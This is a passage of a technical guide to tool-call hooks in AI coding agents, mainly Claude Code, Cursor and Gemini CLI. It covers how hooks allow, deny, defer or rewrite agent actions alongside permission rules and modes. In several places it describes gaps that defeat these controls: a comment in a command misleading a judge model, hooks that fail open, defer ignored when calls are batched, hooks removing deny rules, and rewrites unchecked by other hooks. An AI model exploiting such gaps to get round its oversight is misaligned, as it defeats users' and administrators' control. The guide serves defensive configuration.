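The other value, `approve`, skipped the permission system and showed the reason to the user. If a script omitted the field, the normal permission check applied. Scripts could not force a question to the user until `ask` was added.

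Anthropic has deprecated the top-level `decision` field for `PreToolUse`, but Claude Code still accepts it. It reads `approve` as `allow` and `block` as `deny`, so old scripts keep working. New scripts should use `permissionDecision`. The top-level `decision` field is still the current format for several other events, including `PostToolUse` and `Stop`, so examples that use it aren't always out of date.

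### Blocking a call or stopping the agent

A denial cancels one call, and the agent continues. This is usually what the user wants, but sometimes the whole task should stop. A script could count its denials in a file named after the session ID and, at the fifth blocked install, print this:

```json
{
  "continue": false,
  "stopReason": "Five blocked installs in one session"
}
```

In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, `continue: false` ends the agent loop, and the user sees the `stopReason`. In Claude Code, `continue: false` overrides any decision in the same output, so the agent stops even if the output includes `"permissionDecision": "allow"`. Claude Code also keeps the `stopReason` in the conversation, so the model will see it if the user resumes. In July 2025 the documentation described the `stopReason` as hidden from the model.

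Anthropic says `continue: false` stops the agent, but is less explicit about whether it also blocks the tool call that triggered the hook. To block that call as well, a script can print the JSON object and exit with code 2. Under the rules in the outcome table, Claude Code then blocks the call and still reads the instruction to stop.

Cursor documents no field that lets a `preToolUse` hook stop the agent, so the hook can deny every tool call but the agent can keep trying. Cursor's `continue` field works only on `beforeSubmitPrompt`, which fires when the user sends a message, and setting it to `false` blocks that message.

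### Web services and MCP tools as hooks

Gemini CLI runs only commands as hooks. Claude Code runs commands and has four other kinds of handler, two of which pass the call to a program that is already running.

An HTTP hook sends the JSON description of the tool call to a web address. A company could use one to check every developer's tool calls through a central service, without installing a script on each machine. The service returns its answer in the response body, in the same JSON format that a script would print.

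A service can't block a call through its HTTP status code. Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s, even 403 "Forbidden", as a failed hook and by default lets the call continue. To block the call, the service has to return a success status, such as 200, and put the denial in the body. An empty body with a success status means "no decision". Plain text in the body counts as an error, although it would be acceptable from a script.

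A missing access token can cause the same problem. An HTTP hook can take a token from an environment variable for its request headers, but only if the hook's `allowedEnvVars` list includes that variable. Otherwise Claude Code sends an empty value. A service that requires the token would probably reject the request with status 401, and the tool call would go ahead unchecked.

An MCP tool hook calls a tool on one of the user's MCP servers. The configuration can pass part of the original call to that tool, such as `${tool_input.command}`, and Claude Code treats the text the tool returns as if a script had printed it. MCP tools can also mark a result as an error with `isError: true`. A security scanner might use that to report a dangerous command, but Claude Code treats it as a fault in the hook and continues. To block the command, the scanner has to return a denial in Claude Code's JSON format,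 so an existing tool may need a small wrapper.

The server must also be available. If it is still connecting before a tool call, Claude Code waits, up to a time limit. Claude Code never starts a login for the hook, so the user must sign in to the server beforehand. If the connection fails, the tool call goes ahead without the check.

A hook that runs in the background can't block a tool call. In Claude Code, setting `async: true` on a command hook runs it in the background, which suits logging and slow test runs. The agent doesn't wait for the hook, so any `deny` arrives after the call has run, and Claude Code ignores it.

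### Models as judges

Some rules are hard to express as a text search. "Don't send our source code to an outside server" covers countless commands. For such cases Claude Code and Cursor have prompt hooks, which put the question to a language model. In Claude Code, one could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "prompt",
  "prompt": "Block this if it sends source code to an outside server: $ARGUMENTS",
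  "continueOnBlock": true
}
```

Claude Code replaces `$ARGUMENTS` with the JSON description of the call and sends the text to a Claude model. In July 2026 the default was Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model. The model must answer with `{"ok": true}` or with `ok` set to `false` and a reason:

```json
{
  "ok": false,
  "reason": "The command uploads src/ to an unknown host"
}
```

An answer of `false` denies the call and, unlike a script's denial, ends the agent's turn by default. The reason appears as a warning in the chat. With `continueOnBlock: true`, the agent's model receives the reason as a tool error and can try something else. This was the default before version 2.1.210, so a long unattended job may now end at the first refusal if the user upgraded from an older version without adding the setting.

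Cursor's prompt hooks use the same `ok` and `reason` fields and also run on a fast model by default. They don't work in Cursor's cloud agents, which support only command hooks. A team that relies on a prompt hook in the editor therefore needs a command hook to enforce the same rule in the cloud.

The agent writes part of the text that a prompt hook evaluates, so a command could include a comment such as `# approved by the security team`, which might mislead the model. The comment would not affect a script that searches for a fixed string.

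A prompt hook also receives only the description of the call, so if the agent asks to run `bash deploy.sh`, the judging model gets the file's name but not its contents. An agent hook in Claude Code starts a subagent that can open `deploy.sh`, search the project and take up to 50 turns before it returns the same `ok` field. The default timeout is 60 seconds, compared with 30 for a prompt hook. If the subagent refuses the call, the main agent receives the reason and continues its turn. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production use.

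## What allow, deny and ask do beside the product's own permission rules

Whether a call runs depends on the hook's decision, the product's own permission rules, and whether the user has switched prompts off. If a hook approves `git push` while a rule forbids it, the harness has to give one of them priority.

### The order of checks in Claude Code

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets matching calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as of May 2026, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

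If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as of September 2026, lists six modes:

- `default`, or Manual mode, prompts before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.
- `acceptEdits` also lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, such as `mv`, inside the working directory.
- `plan` normally holds back edits until the user approves a plan.
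- `auto` has a second model, the classifier, review calls in place of the user.
- `dontAsk` denies every call that would otherwise bring up a prompt.
- `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all prompts.

`PreToolUse` hooks run before any of this. For a typical call, the sequence is:

1. Claude Code runs the matching hooks. If one returns `deny` or exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call.
2. Claude Code checks the deny and ask rules, whatever the hooks returned.
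3. If neither kind matches, a hook's `allow` lets the call run without a prompt, and a hook's `ask` brings up the prompt.
4. If the hooks returned no decision, the allow rules and the permission mode decide.

A hook's denial holds in every mode, even `bypassPermissions`. Someone who runs the agent unattended in a container with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` can still use a hook to block `git push`. Anthropic recommends such hooks for policies that users shouldn't be able to escape by changing modes. Deny rules also hold in `bypassPermissions` mode.

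### Each verdict against each rule

This table shows what happens to a `git push` in Manual mode. If several rules match, the strictest one counts.

| Hook's verdict | Deny rule matches | Ask rule matches | Allow rule matches | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `ask` | Blocked | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| `allow` | Blocked | Prompt | Runs | Runs |
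| None | Blocked | Prompt | Runs | Prompt |

A hook's `allow` changes the result only in the last cell of its row, where it skips the prompt that Manual mode would have shown. A hook's `ask` and `deny` can both override an allow rule.

Anthropic therefore suggests putting `Bash` on the allow list, so shell commands run without prompts, and adding a hook that rejects the few commands that should never run.

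A hook can also check conditions that are hard to express in a permission rule. The rule `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)` is meant to limit downloads to GitHub, but it doesn't match `curl -X GET http://github.com/...` or the same address with `https`. A hook script can extract the address from the command and check its domain against a list of allowed domains.

Exceptions need more care. Suppose a team wants to block every push except one to the `docs` branch. With a deny rule for `Bash(git push *)`, a hook that returns `allow` for the `docs` branch has no effect. The team has to leave out the deny rule and put both halves of the policy in the script:

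```python
command = call["tool_input"]["command"]

if command == "git push origin docs":
    decision = "allow"
elif "git push" in command:
    decision = "deny"
else:
    decision = None     # print nothing
```

The script approves a command only if the whole command matches an allowed one, but it denies any command that contains a forbidden fragment. If it approved any command containing `git push origin docs`, it would also approve `git push origin docs && rm -rf src`.

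### What an approval doesn't skip

Some calls need more than a hook's `allow`, even when no ask rule matches. Anthropic's November 2026 reference and its page on permission modes give these cases:

- `rm` and `rmdir` commands that target a critical path, such as the root or home directory
- reads from network paths
- connector tools that the user's organisation has set to "ask"
- MCP tools whose server marks them as requiring user interaction
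- tools that an application built on Anthropic's Agent SDK marks `always_ask`, unless the permission mode itself approves the call

If a hook approves `rm -rf ~`, Claude Code still prompts in Manual and `bypassPermissions` modes. In `dontAsk` mode it denies the command, and in `auto` mode the classifier reviews it.

The built-in tool `AskUserQuestion` gets the user's answers to questions, and `ExitPlanMode` gets the user's approval of a plan. `allow` alone isn't enough for either tool, because the hook must also supply input through a rewrite.

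Shell commands that the agent starts through the Monitor tool are another exception. A hook with the matcher `Bash` can deny them or force a prompt, but its `allow` has no effect on them. To approve them, the hook needs a matcher that includes Monitor, such as `Bash|Monitor`.

### Why silence isn't approval

If a hook prints nothing, or returns valid JSON without a decision, such as a note for the model, Claude Code applies its permission rules and permission mode to the call.

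Most hooks check for one problem. A script that searches for passwords can show that a command contains none, but that doesn't make `git push --force` safe. A logging hook with the matcher `*` checks nothing. If returning no decision counted as approval, installing that hook would turn off the permission prompts for nearly every tool.

The script therefore has to print `allow` to approve a call. Printing it makes sense only for calls the script has checked completely.

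### When several hooks disagree

Once all matching hooks have finished, Claude Code applies the most restrictive result, in the order `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow`. If a personal hook returns `allow` for `npm publish`, a project hook returns `ask` and a company hook returns `deny`, Claude Code blocks the call. Without the company hook, it would prompt the user.

A hook that returns no decision isn't counted in this ranking. If one hook returns `allow` and five others print nothing, the result is `allow`. A security hook therefore has to return `ask` or `deny` to override another hook's approval.

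A denial also can't undo what another hook has done. If a hook creates a release tag before `npm publish` and another hook denies the command, the tag still exists. Scripts with side effects like this belong on `PostToolUse`, which fires only after the tool has succeeded.

When a hook's `ask` leads to a prompt, Claude Code labels the prompt with the hook's origin. `[settings]` marks a hook from any settings file, `[plugin:<name>]` marks one from the named plugin, and `[skill]` marks one from a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. A user who starts getting prompts for harmless commands can tell from the label where to look for the hook.

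### How "ask" works in auto mode

Many Claude Code users no longer see routine permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to the September documentation, non-interactive runs, started with the `-p` flag, still begin in `default` mode.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the permission rules. It then approves read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not their results. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent can try something else.

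A hook's `ask` normally bypasses the classifier and goes to the user. A team can therefore let the agent work in auto mode and still have a person confirm every production deployment. The documentation gives two exceptions:

- Claude Code's own checks may flag the same call, for example because it writes to a protected path or asks to run outside the sandbox. The classifier can then deny the call before the user sees a prompt. If it approves the call, the prompt normally still appears.
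- Subagents in auto mode deliver their reports through a tool called `SubagentHandback`. No prompt appears for this tool, so `ask` doesn't hold the report back. A hook has to return `deny` to stop it.

In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command may include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Claude Code omits this option when a hook or an ask rule forced the prompt, because the same prompt would still appear in auto mode.

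When Claude Code enters auto mode, it drops allow rules that cover arbitrary code, including `Bash` and the equivalent `Bash(*)`. The hook still blocks the commands it rejects, but other commands no longer run automatically, and many go to the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in effect.

A hook that rewrites a call can cause a further complication, since auto mode may deny the changed version.

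The other modes treat `ask` differently. In `dontAsk` mode nobody answers prompts, so a call that needs one is denied. Anthropic's list of actions that still prompt in `bypassPermissions` mode includes calls that match an ask rule but doesn't mention a hook's `ask`. If a person must confirm a command even in that mode, an ask rule is the safer choice.

### Pausing a run with "defer"

In an unattended run, a hook can return `defer` instead of `ask`, and the program that started the run can get the answer from a web page or a chat channel. This works only in runs with the `-p` flag.

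Suppose a company's release program starts Claude Code and wants a manager to approve each deployment:

1. The model requests `./deploy.sh production`, and the `PreToolUse` hook returns `defer`.
2. Claude Code doesn't run the command. It ends the turn, keeps the pending call in the saved session and returns a result to the release program.
3. The release program reads the pending call from the result and asks the manager.
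4. After the manager answers, the program resumes the session with `claude -p --resume` and the session ID.
5. The same call triggers the hook again. This time the hook finds the manager's answer, perhaps in a file that the release program wrote, and returns `allow` or `deny`.

The result in step 2 looks like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "type": "result",
  "subtype": "success",
  "stop_reason": "tool_deferred",
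  "session_id": "s-41",
  "deferred_tool_use": {
    "id": "toolu_77",
    "name": "Bash",
    "input": { "command": "./deploy.sh production" }
  }
}
```

A deferred call has no time limit of its own, so the manager can take days, but Claude Code deletes sessions after 30 days by default. If the program resumes too early, the hook can return `defer` again. The program shouldn't send a new prompt while it waits, because the model would answer that prompt without running the pending call.

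The resumed run also doesn't inherit most permission modes. If the first run used `dontAsk`, the release program has to set that mode again, or the rest of the job will run under different permission rules.

`defer` isn't a reliable barrier by itself. Claude Code ignores it in interactive sessions, and otherwise honours it only if the model requests a single tool call in that turn. If the model requests the deployment and a file read together, Claude Code ignores `defer` with a warning and sends the deployment through the normal permission checks. An allow rule for `./deploy.sh` would then let it run before the manager has seen it. A configuration with a hook that defers a dangerous command therefore shouldn't also contain a rule that allows it.

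### PreToolUse and PermissionRequest

Claude Code has a second event, `PermissionRequest`, at which a hook can approve or deny a call on the user's behalf. It fires after `PreToolUse`, when Claude Code is about to show a permission prompt.

| | `PreToolUse` | `PermissionRequest` |
|---|---|---|
| When it fires | Before nearly every tool call | When a call needs a permission prompt |
| Possible decisions | `allow`, `deny`, `ask`, `defer` | `allow`, `deny` |
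| Field for the decision | `permissionDecision` | `decision.behavior` |
| Exit code 2 | Blocks the call | Has no effect |
| Can change permission rules | No | Yes |

A guard against dangerous commands belongs on `PreToolUse`, because `PermissionRequest` fires only when there is a prompt, and there may be none if an allow rule covers the command or the user has switched prompts off. A script that blocks with exit code 2 would also stop working if moved to `PermissionRequest`, where that exit code doesn't block anything.

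`PermissionRequest` is better for reducing interruptions. The hook runs only when the user would otherwise have to answer, and it can save the answer. This output approves `npm test` and adds an allow rule for the rest of the session:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PermissionRequest",
    "decision": {
      "behavior": "allow",
      "updatedPermissions": [
        {
          "type": "addRules",
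          "rules": [{ "toolName": "Bash", "ruleContent": "npm test" }],
          "behavior": "allow",
          "destination": "session"
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

With a different `destination`, Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file, where it outlasts the session. The hook can also change the permission mode, but it can switch to `bypassPermissions` only if the user made that mode available at launch. The matcher should be narrow, because with `.*` a hook that always returns `allow` would approve file writes and shell commands that the user has never seen.

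A matching deny rule blocks the call even if a `PermissionRequest` hook approves it. The hook also doesn't fire for the prompt shown when a sandboxed command requests network access.

Anthropic's July 2026 guide said that `PermissionRequest` hooks don't fire in `-p` runs. The newer reference describes cases where they do. For a background subagent that can't show a prompt, Claude Code runs the hooks and denies the call if none returns a decision. If another program is handling the prompts, the hooks run alongside it and Claude Code uses whichever decision comes first. For an unattended job that must also work on older versions, `PreToolUse` is the safer event.

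### Cursor

In Cursor, the effect of `ask` depends on the event. Cursor's documentation gave these results in September 2026:

| Event | Effect of `ask` |
|---|---|
| `preToolUse` | Cursor accepts the value but doesn't enforce it |
| `beforeShellExecution` | A listed decision |
| `beforeMCPExecution` | A listed decision |
| `beforeReadFile` | Not a listed decision |
| `subagentStart` | Cursor treats it as `deny` |

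A hook that needs the user to confirm a shell command or an MCP call should use the narrower event for that action. File writes have no such event, so a hook can block a write but has no documented way to ask the user to confirm it.

When hooks give conflicting answers, Cursor follows the one from the highest-priority source, in the order enterprise, team, project, user. Read literally, this means that an enterprise hook's `allow` could override a `deny` from the user's own hook, which can't happen in Claude Code. Users who rely on their own hooks to block actions should test them alongside the company's hooks.

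By mid-July 2026, users had complained that hook verdicts were too weak. In *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct asked Cursor to let `preToolUse` hooks overrule both the `permissions.json` file and the allowlists stored in the editor. According to the request, only `deny` changed what ran, so a project couldn't use a hook to require approval for sensitive commands or skip it for safe ones. Someone replying for Cursor agreed that "only deny is respected" and mentioned an open bug ticket whose priority had gone up after several reports.

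A later post in the thread reported that Cursor treats `{}`, an answer with no decision, as `allow` instead of falling back on the user's allowlist. The post called this a potential route to arbitrary code execution. If the report is right, a logging hook that prints `{}` for every command would approve all of them.

The reply about the bug ticket doesn't confirm this second report, which is hard to reconcile with the first. If `allow` can't override the allowlist, treating `{}` as `allow` shouldn't override it either. The posters may have used different versions or events, but neither gives a version number.

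The problem with `ask` remained in the September documentation, about two months after the exchange, and no later source shows a fix. The documentation doesn't define the effect of `{}`. Users can test this by setting up a hook that prints only `{}` and then having the agent run a harmless command that isn't on the allowlist. If the command normally needs approval but runs without a prompt, the hook is approving it, which makes a broad matcher on a logging hook dangerous.

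### Gemini CLI

As of August 2026, Google's hooks reference documents no `ask` decision for `BeforeTool`, so a hook can't ask a person to approve a call. Gemini CLI's policy engine, its system of permission rules, can. A team that wants confirmation before `git push` should use a policy rule and keep the hook for calls the team can reject outright.

The names `allow` and `deny` don't show whether `allow` skips the confirmation prompt or only means that the hook doesn't block the call. They also don't show whether the hook runs before or after the policy engine. If the policy engine runs first, the hook doesn't run on calls that a rule denies, so they are missing from its log. The user might also approve a command that the hook then rejects.

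A short test answers both questions for the installed version. It needs a policy rule that requires confirmation for a harmless command, and a `BeforeTool` hook that writes the time to a log and returns `allow`:

- If the log entry appears while the prompt is still waiting, the hook ran first and its `allow` didn't skip the confirmation.
- If the entry appears only after the user approves the command, the policy engine ran first.
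- If the command runs without a prompt and the log has an entry, the hook's `allow` skipped the confirmation.

Until someone runs that test, it is safest to assume `allow` might skip the prompt, and to have the script print no decision for commands it hasn't fully checked.

### Should a hook be able to overrule a deny rule?

ragnoroct's request covers two different powers. Enforcing `ask` would only add a human check, so it is hard to see a safety argument against it, and Claude Code already does it. The real disagreement is about whether a hook's `allow` should override an explicit prohibition.

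Anthropic says Claude Code hooks can tighten restrictions but can't loosen them beyond what the permission rules allow. A script that mistakenly prints its approval too early can skip a prompt, but it can't cancel a deny rule. An administrator can therefore read the list of deny rules and know they apply, without checking every script on every developer's machine.

The limit does little against a malicious hook, because the hook is itself a program on the user's machine and could run `git push` without going through Claude Code. A `PermissionRequest` hook can also get around the limit within the documented protocol by returning a `removeRules` update, which removes permission rules, including deny rules.

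The best argument for letting a hook's approval override a deny rule is that the rule would still apply if the hook crashed. Suppose a team wants to allow `git push` only after the tests have passed. The natural design is a deny rule for all pushes and a hook that lifts it when the tests pass. Claude Code's order of checks prevents this. The team has to drop the deny rule and have the hook block pushes instead, so by default a crash removes the block.

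`dontAsk` mode comes close to the design the team wanted. In this mode, Claude Code denies any call that would need a prompt, but it runs calls that a `PreToolUse` hook approves. With no allow rule for `git push`, the push runs only if the hook returns `allow`. If the hook crashes, or a mistake in the matcher keeps it from starting, Claude Code denies the push. But the team also has to approve in advance every other action the agent needs, so the mode suits a build server better than a developer's daily work.

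## Hooks that change a tool call before it runs

A hook can rewrite a tool call as well as block or allow it. To rewrite a call, the hook returns new arguments, and the harness runs the tool with those. For example, a team could use a hook to change `npm install` to `npm ci` without denying the call and making the model try again.

Claude Code gained this ability in version 2.0.10 on October 8, 2025, according to a copy of the changelog on the third-party site Claude Fast. Hooks had existed for a little over three months by then. Cursor must have added rewriting after version 1.7, which lacked the `preToolUse` event that rewriting depends on. Google had documented rewriting in its Gemini CLI reference by August 2026.

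### Replacing the arguments or merging them

Suppose the model requests this `Bash` call in Claude Code. The timeout is in milliseconds, so the command may run for 120 seconds:

```json
{
  "command": "npm install",
  "description": "Install dependencies",
  "timeout": 120000
}
```

The hook returns its new arguments in a field called `updatedInput`:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
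    "updatedInput": { "command": "npm ci" }
  }
}
```

Claude Code replaces the whole argument object with the hook's version, so the tool runs with this:

```json
{ "command": "npm ci" }
```

The timeout and the description are gone. Losing the timeout may do little harm, since the argument is optional, but other losses are worse. If the model starts a development server with `run_in_background` set to `true` and the hook returns only a new command, the server starts in the foreground. If a hook corrects the text of an `Edit` call and leaves out `replace_all`, the tool no longer replaces every occurrence.

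Gemini CLI merges instead. Its hooks return the new arguments in `hookSpecificOutput.tool_input`, and Google describes them as merging with the model's arguments and overriding them. Gemini CLI's shell tool has its own set of arguments, so a similar call might specify a directory:

```json
{
  "command": "npm install",
  "description": "Install dependencies",
  "dir_path": "packages/shop"
}
```

The hook again returns only the command:

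```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "tool_input": { "command": "npm ci" }
  }
}
```

This time the other arguments survive:

```json
{
  "command": "npm ci",
  "description": "Install dependencies",
  "dir_path": "packages/shop"
}
```

Gemini CLI merges the arguments a hook returns into the original object. If it replaced the whole object, `npm ci` would run in the wrong directory. Merging has the smaller drawback that a hook can't remove an argument by leaving it out. To keep a command out of the background, for example, the hook has to return `"is_background": false`.

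Crush, a terminal coding agent from Charm, borrows most of its hook format from Claude Code but deliberately merges a hook's changes into the original arguments. In an example from Charm's *Hooks* page, as of May 2026, a hook changes `npm test` to `bun test` and the call keeps its 60-second timeout. The merge is shallow, so Crush replaces nested objects whole. If an MCP tool call has the argument `"filter": {"repo": "shop", "state": "open"}` and a hook returns `"filter": {"state": "closed"}`, the call loses the repository name.

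Cursor's documentation doesn't make clear whether a hook's `updated_input` replaces the tool's original arguments or is merged into them. It defines the field as "Modified tool input to use instead", which sounds like replacement. But in the sample next to that definition, the model's call has a `command` and a `working_directory`, and the hook returns only `{"command": "npm ci"}`, so replacement would lose the directory. One way to find out is to have the agent run a command in a subdirectory while a hook returns only `{"command": "pwd"}`. If the output is the subdirectory, Cursor merged the arguments.

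A hook can avoid the whole problem by copying the original arguments and changing only what it needs:

```python
new_input = dict(call["tool_input"])
new_input["command"] = "npm ci"
```

Returning `new_input` gives the same result whether the product replaces or merges.

In Cursor, a `preToolUse` hook can change a command but can't make Cursor ask the user to confirm it, because Cursor doesn't enforce `ask` for that event. A team that wants both would also need a `beforeShellExecution` hook to ask for confirmation, since Cursor documents no `updated_input` for that event. The team should log what the `beforeShellExecution` hook receives to check that it's the changed command.

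### Two hooks that rewrite the same call

Suppose a team has two hooks for shell commands:

- The lock-file hook replaces the text `npm install` with `npm ci`.
- The security hook adds `--ignore-scripts` to any npm installation, which keeps downloaded packages from running their own scripts while npm installs them.

The model requests `npm install`, and the team wants `npm ci --ignore-scripts`.

Claude Code starts both hooks at the same time and gives each the original command. The lock-file hook returns `npm ci`, and the security hook returns `npm install --ignore-scripts`. Claude Code uses one of them and discards the other. In July 2026, Anthropic's guide said that the last hook to finish took effect, so the result depended on which script was slower. The November version, *Automate actions with hooks*, says only that Claude Code doesn't merge the rewrites or guarantee which one the tool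 runs with. A test in which the right command runs is therefore weak evidence that it will run the next time.

Crush also runs hooks in parallel, but it merges their changes in the order the hooks appear in the configuration file. Both hooks change `command`, so the later change overwrites the earlier one. If the security hook comes second, Crush always runs `npm install --ignore-scripts`, but the team still loses the other hook's rule.

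Crush keeps both changes when the hooks change different arguments. If the second hook raised the timeout to 300 seconds and left the command alone, Crush would run `npm ci` with the longer timeout. In Claude Code, each hook would return a complete set of arguments, so one of the two changes would still be lost.

Mistral Vibe, Mistral's terminal agent, is the only one of the three that produces the command the team wants. A hook's rewrite replaces all the arguments, as in Claude Code, but according to Mistral's documentation as of December 2026, rewrites "compose left-to-right across hooks". This most naturally means that each hook receives the previous hook's version, because if every hook received the original arguments, the last rewrite would overwrite the others. The same page describes a hook's input as the model's raw arguments, which on this reading is true only for the first hook.

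| Agent | Lock-file hook first | Security hook first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `npm ci` or `npm install --ignore-scripts` | `npm ci` or `npm install --ignore-scripts` |
| Crush | `npm install --ignore-scripts` | `npm ci` |
| Mistral Vibe | `npm ci --ignore-scripts` | `npm ci --ignore-scripts` |

Order can still matter in Mistral Vibe. If the lock-file hook matched only the exact command `npm install`, it would ignore `npm install --ignore-scripts`, so it would have to run first.

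Gemini CLI's `sequential` setting runs the hooks in a group one after another, but Google's reference doesn't specify whether the second hook receives the first one's changes. Cursor resolves conflicts in favour of the higher-priority source, so a company's rewrite should override a project's. That rule doesn't cover conflicts between two hooks in the same file.

Anthropic advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input. The team in the example can put both changes in one script, which applies them in a fixed order. The team should also check for plugin hooks that rewrite the same input, since their changes can conflict with the script's. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu shows where each hook came from and what it runs.

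### What the harness checks after a rewrite

Claude Code applies its permission rules to the arguments the hook returns. If a hook changes `npm install` to `npm ci`, a deny rule for `npm install` doesn't block the call. An allow rule for `npm install` doesn't cover the new command either, so in Manual mode Claude Code prompts the user. To avoid the prompt, the team can add an allow rule for `npm ci`, or the hook can return `allow` with the rewrite. If the hook returns `defer`, Claude Code ignores the rewrite.

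Other hooks do not recheck a call after one hook changes it. Hooks run at the same time, so a guard that searches for dangerous commands checks only the command the model wrote. If a faulty hook changed a harmless command into `rm -rf src`, the guard would miss it, but a deny rule would still catch it. Deny rules are therefore safer for absolute bans when several people add hooks to the same project.

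Crush has a related gap. Under Charm's rules, Crush skips the prompt if one hook approves and no other hook objects, and it merges the hooks' rewrites separately. If one hook approves `npm test` and another changes the command to `./deploy.sh`, then under these rules `./deploy.sh` would run without a prompt, although the approving hook checked only `npm test`.

Mistral Vibe checks the new arguments against the tool's schema, the list of fields the tool accepts and their types. If they don't fit, Vibe denies the call. A hook that returns a new timeout but omits the command would cause a visible denial. The check can't detect a missing optional argument, since a call without it is still valid.

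Two details in Claude Code can leave a command unchanged:

- For commands run through the Monitor tool, a rewrite, like an `allow`, takes effect only if the hook's matcher includes Monitor.
- A `PermissionRequest` hook can rewrite a call too, with `updatedInput` inside its `decision` object and only when it allows the call. Claude Code checks the new arguments against the deny and ask rules. But without a prompt the hook never runs, so an allow rule for `npm install` would let the original command through.

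### Rewrites in auto mode

In auto mode, a classifier on Anthropic's server may review the model's command before the hook changes it. The review then covers a command that no longer exists. When a hook returns `updatedInput` without a decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call for this reason. In terminal and VS Code sessions with a direct connection to Anthropic's API, the model can then recover:

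1. The model requests `npm install`, and the server reviews it.
2. The hook changes the command to `npm ci`. Claude Code denies the call and tells the model that a hook changed the input after the review.
3. In its next response, the model requests `npm ci` itself, and the server reviews that.
4. The hook runs again. It can deny the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code drops any further rewrite, so the command that runs is the one the server reviewed.

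Without the last rule, a hook that always changed something could keep the call looping. For example, a security hook that added `--ignore-scripts` to every install command would add it again on the second attempt.

Most users with a simple rewriting script won't run into this denial, because in these sessions Anthropic exempts command hooks defined in settings files or plugins when they change shell commands or file edits. HTTP hooks are not exempt, nor are command hooks that rewrite MCP tool calls. Even an exempt hook can trigger the denial if a hook has changed an earlier call in the same response, or if the call is a request to run a `Bash` command outside the sandbox.

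### What the user and the model see

If a Claude Code hook rewrites a tool call and returns `ask`, the permission prompt shows the changed arguments, so the user approves the command that will run, such as `npm ci`. Mistral Vibe also shows the rewritten arguments in its prompt.

Vibe also puts the rewritten arguments into the conversation history, so in later turns the model's earlier message contains a request for `npm ci`. This keeps the recorded call consistent with its output, though the model may have written "I'll run npm install" just before it.

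Anthropic describes no such correction for Claude Code. A hook there can mention the change in `additionalContext`:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "updatedInput": {
      "command": "npm ci",
      "description": "Install dependencies",
      "timeout": 120000
    },
    "additionalContext": "A project hook ran npm ci in place of npm install"
  }
}
```

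Crush has a `context` field for the same purpose. Cursor passes `agent_message` to the model only when the hook denies the call, so a second hook on `postToolUse` has to send any note about a rewrite in its `additional_context` field. Gemini CLI has a similar field for `AfterTool` hooks, which run after a tool finishes.

An audit log written by a hook that runs after the tool may not show the command that actually ran. In Claude Code, a `PostToolUse` hook receives the command that ran, and Mistral Vibe's equivalent receives the rewritten arguments. Google says that an `AfterTool` hook in Gemini CLI receives "the original arguments". If that wording is literally accurate, a log from that hook would record `npm install` even though `npm ci` ran.

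Developers can also use a log of this kind to spot a rewrite that never took effect. A GitHub bug report mirrored on the site Good First Issue describes a case involving RTK, a tool that shortens command output to save tokens. RTK's hook changes `ls -la` to `rtk ls -la`. A Claude Code user found that the model still received the long listing, with permissions, owners and dates, although the hook had returned the rewrite. The hook had deliberately returned no permission decision, so that Claude Code would prompt the user. According to Anthropic's current reference, Claude Code accepts rewrites without a decision, so the cause may have been a bug in one version or something in that user's setup. Adding `allow` as a workaround would also approve every command the hook rewrites.

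### Removing secrets from a call

A hook can keep confidential text from leaving the machine by rewriting the tool call. When the model tries to post a comment to a public issue tracker through an MCP server, a hook could replace the company's internal server names before the call runs. Anthropic recommends `PreToolUse` for text sent out through a tool and `PostToolUse` for text a tool returns.

The rewrite only keeps the secret from reaching the tool call's recipient. The secret was already in the model's context when the model wrote the call, and it may remain in the transcript on disk. A Claude Code hook also can't remove a password from the user's message, because no event lets the hook replace the prompt.

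Redacting text that the agent writes to a file can cause errors later. If the model writes a real password into a configuration file and the hook changes it to `REDACTED`, the agent might run a program that fails to log in, then look for the fault in the program. It might also try to edit the line with the password, which would fail because the file doesn't contain the text the model wrote. For files, it usually works better to deny the call with a message telling the model to read the password from an environment variable.

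Charm's example secret scrubber for Crush contains two mistakes that are easy to copy. The script passes every shell command through a scrubbing program and returns the result with `"decision": "allow"`, so it approves every command it handles, including dangerous ones. It also pastes the command between quotation marks in a JSON template, so a command that contains quotation marks, such as `echo "done"`, makes the JSON invalid. A scrubbing hook should leave out the decision and build its response with a JSON library.

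### Answering a question for the user

Claude Code's `AskUserQuestion` tool shows the user one to four multiple-choice questions. A company that runs Claude Code behind its own web page may want to show the questions on that page. Since version 2.1.85, a `PreToolUse` hook can supply the answers by returning `allow` with `updatedInput`, according to *Claude Code Changelog*. Anthropic's weekly digest dates that version to late March 2026.

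Because `updatedInput` replaces everything, the hook has to return the original questions along with the answers:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "allow",
    "updatedInput": {
      "questions": [
        {
          "question": "Which database?",
          "header": "Database",
          "options": [
            { "label": "SQLite", "description": "One local file" },
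            { "label": "PostgreSQL", "description": "A separate server" }
          ],
          "multiSelect": false
        }
      ],
      "answers": { "Which database?": "SQLite" }
    }
  }
}
```

Each key in `answers` is the full text of a question. If a question allows several choices, the hook joins the chosen labels with commas.

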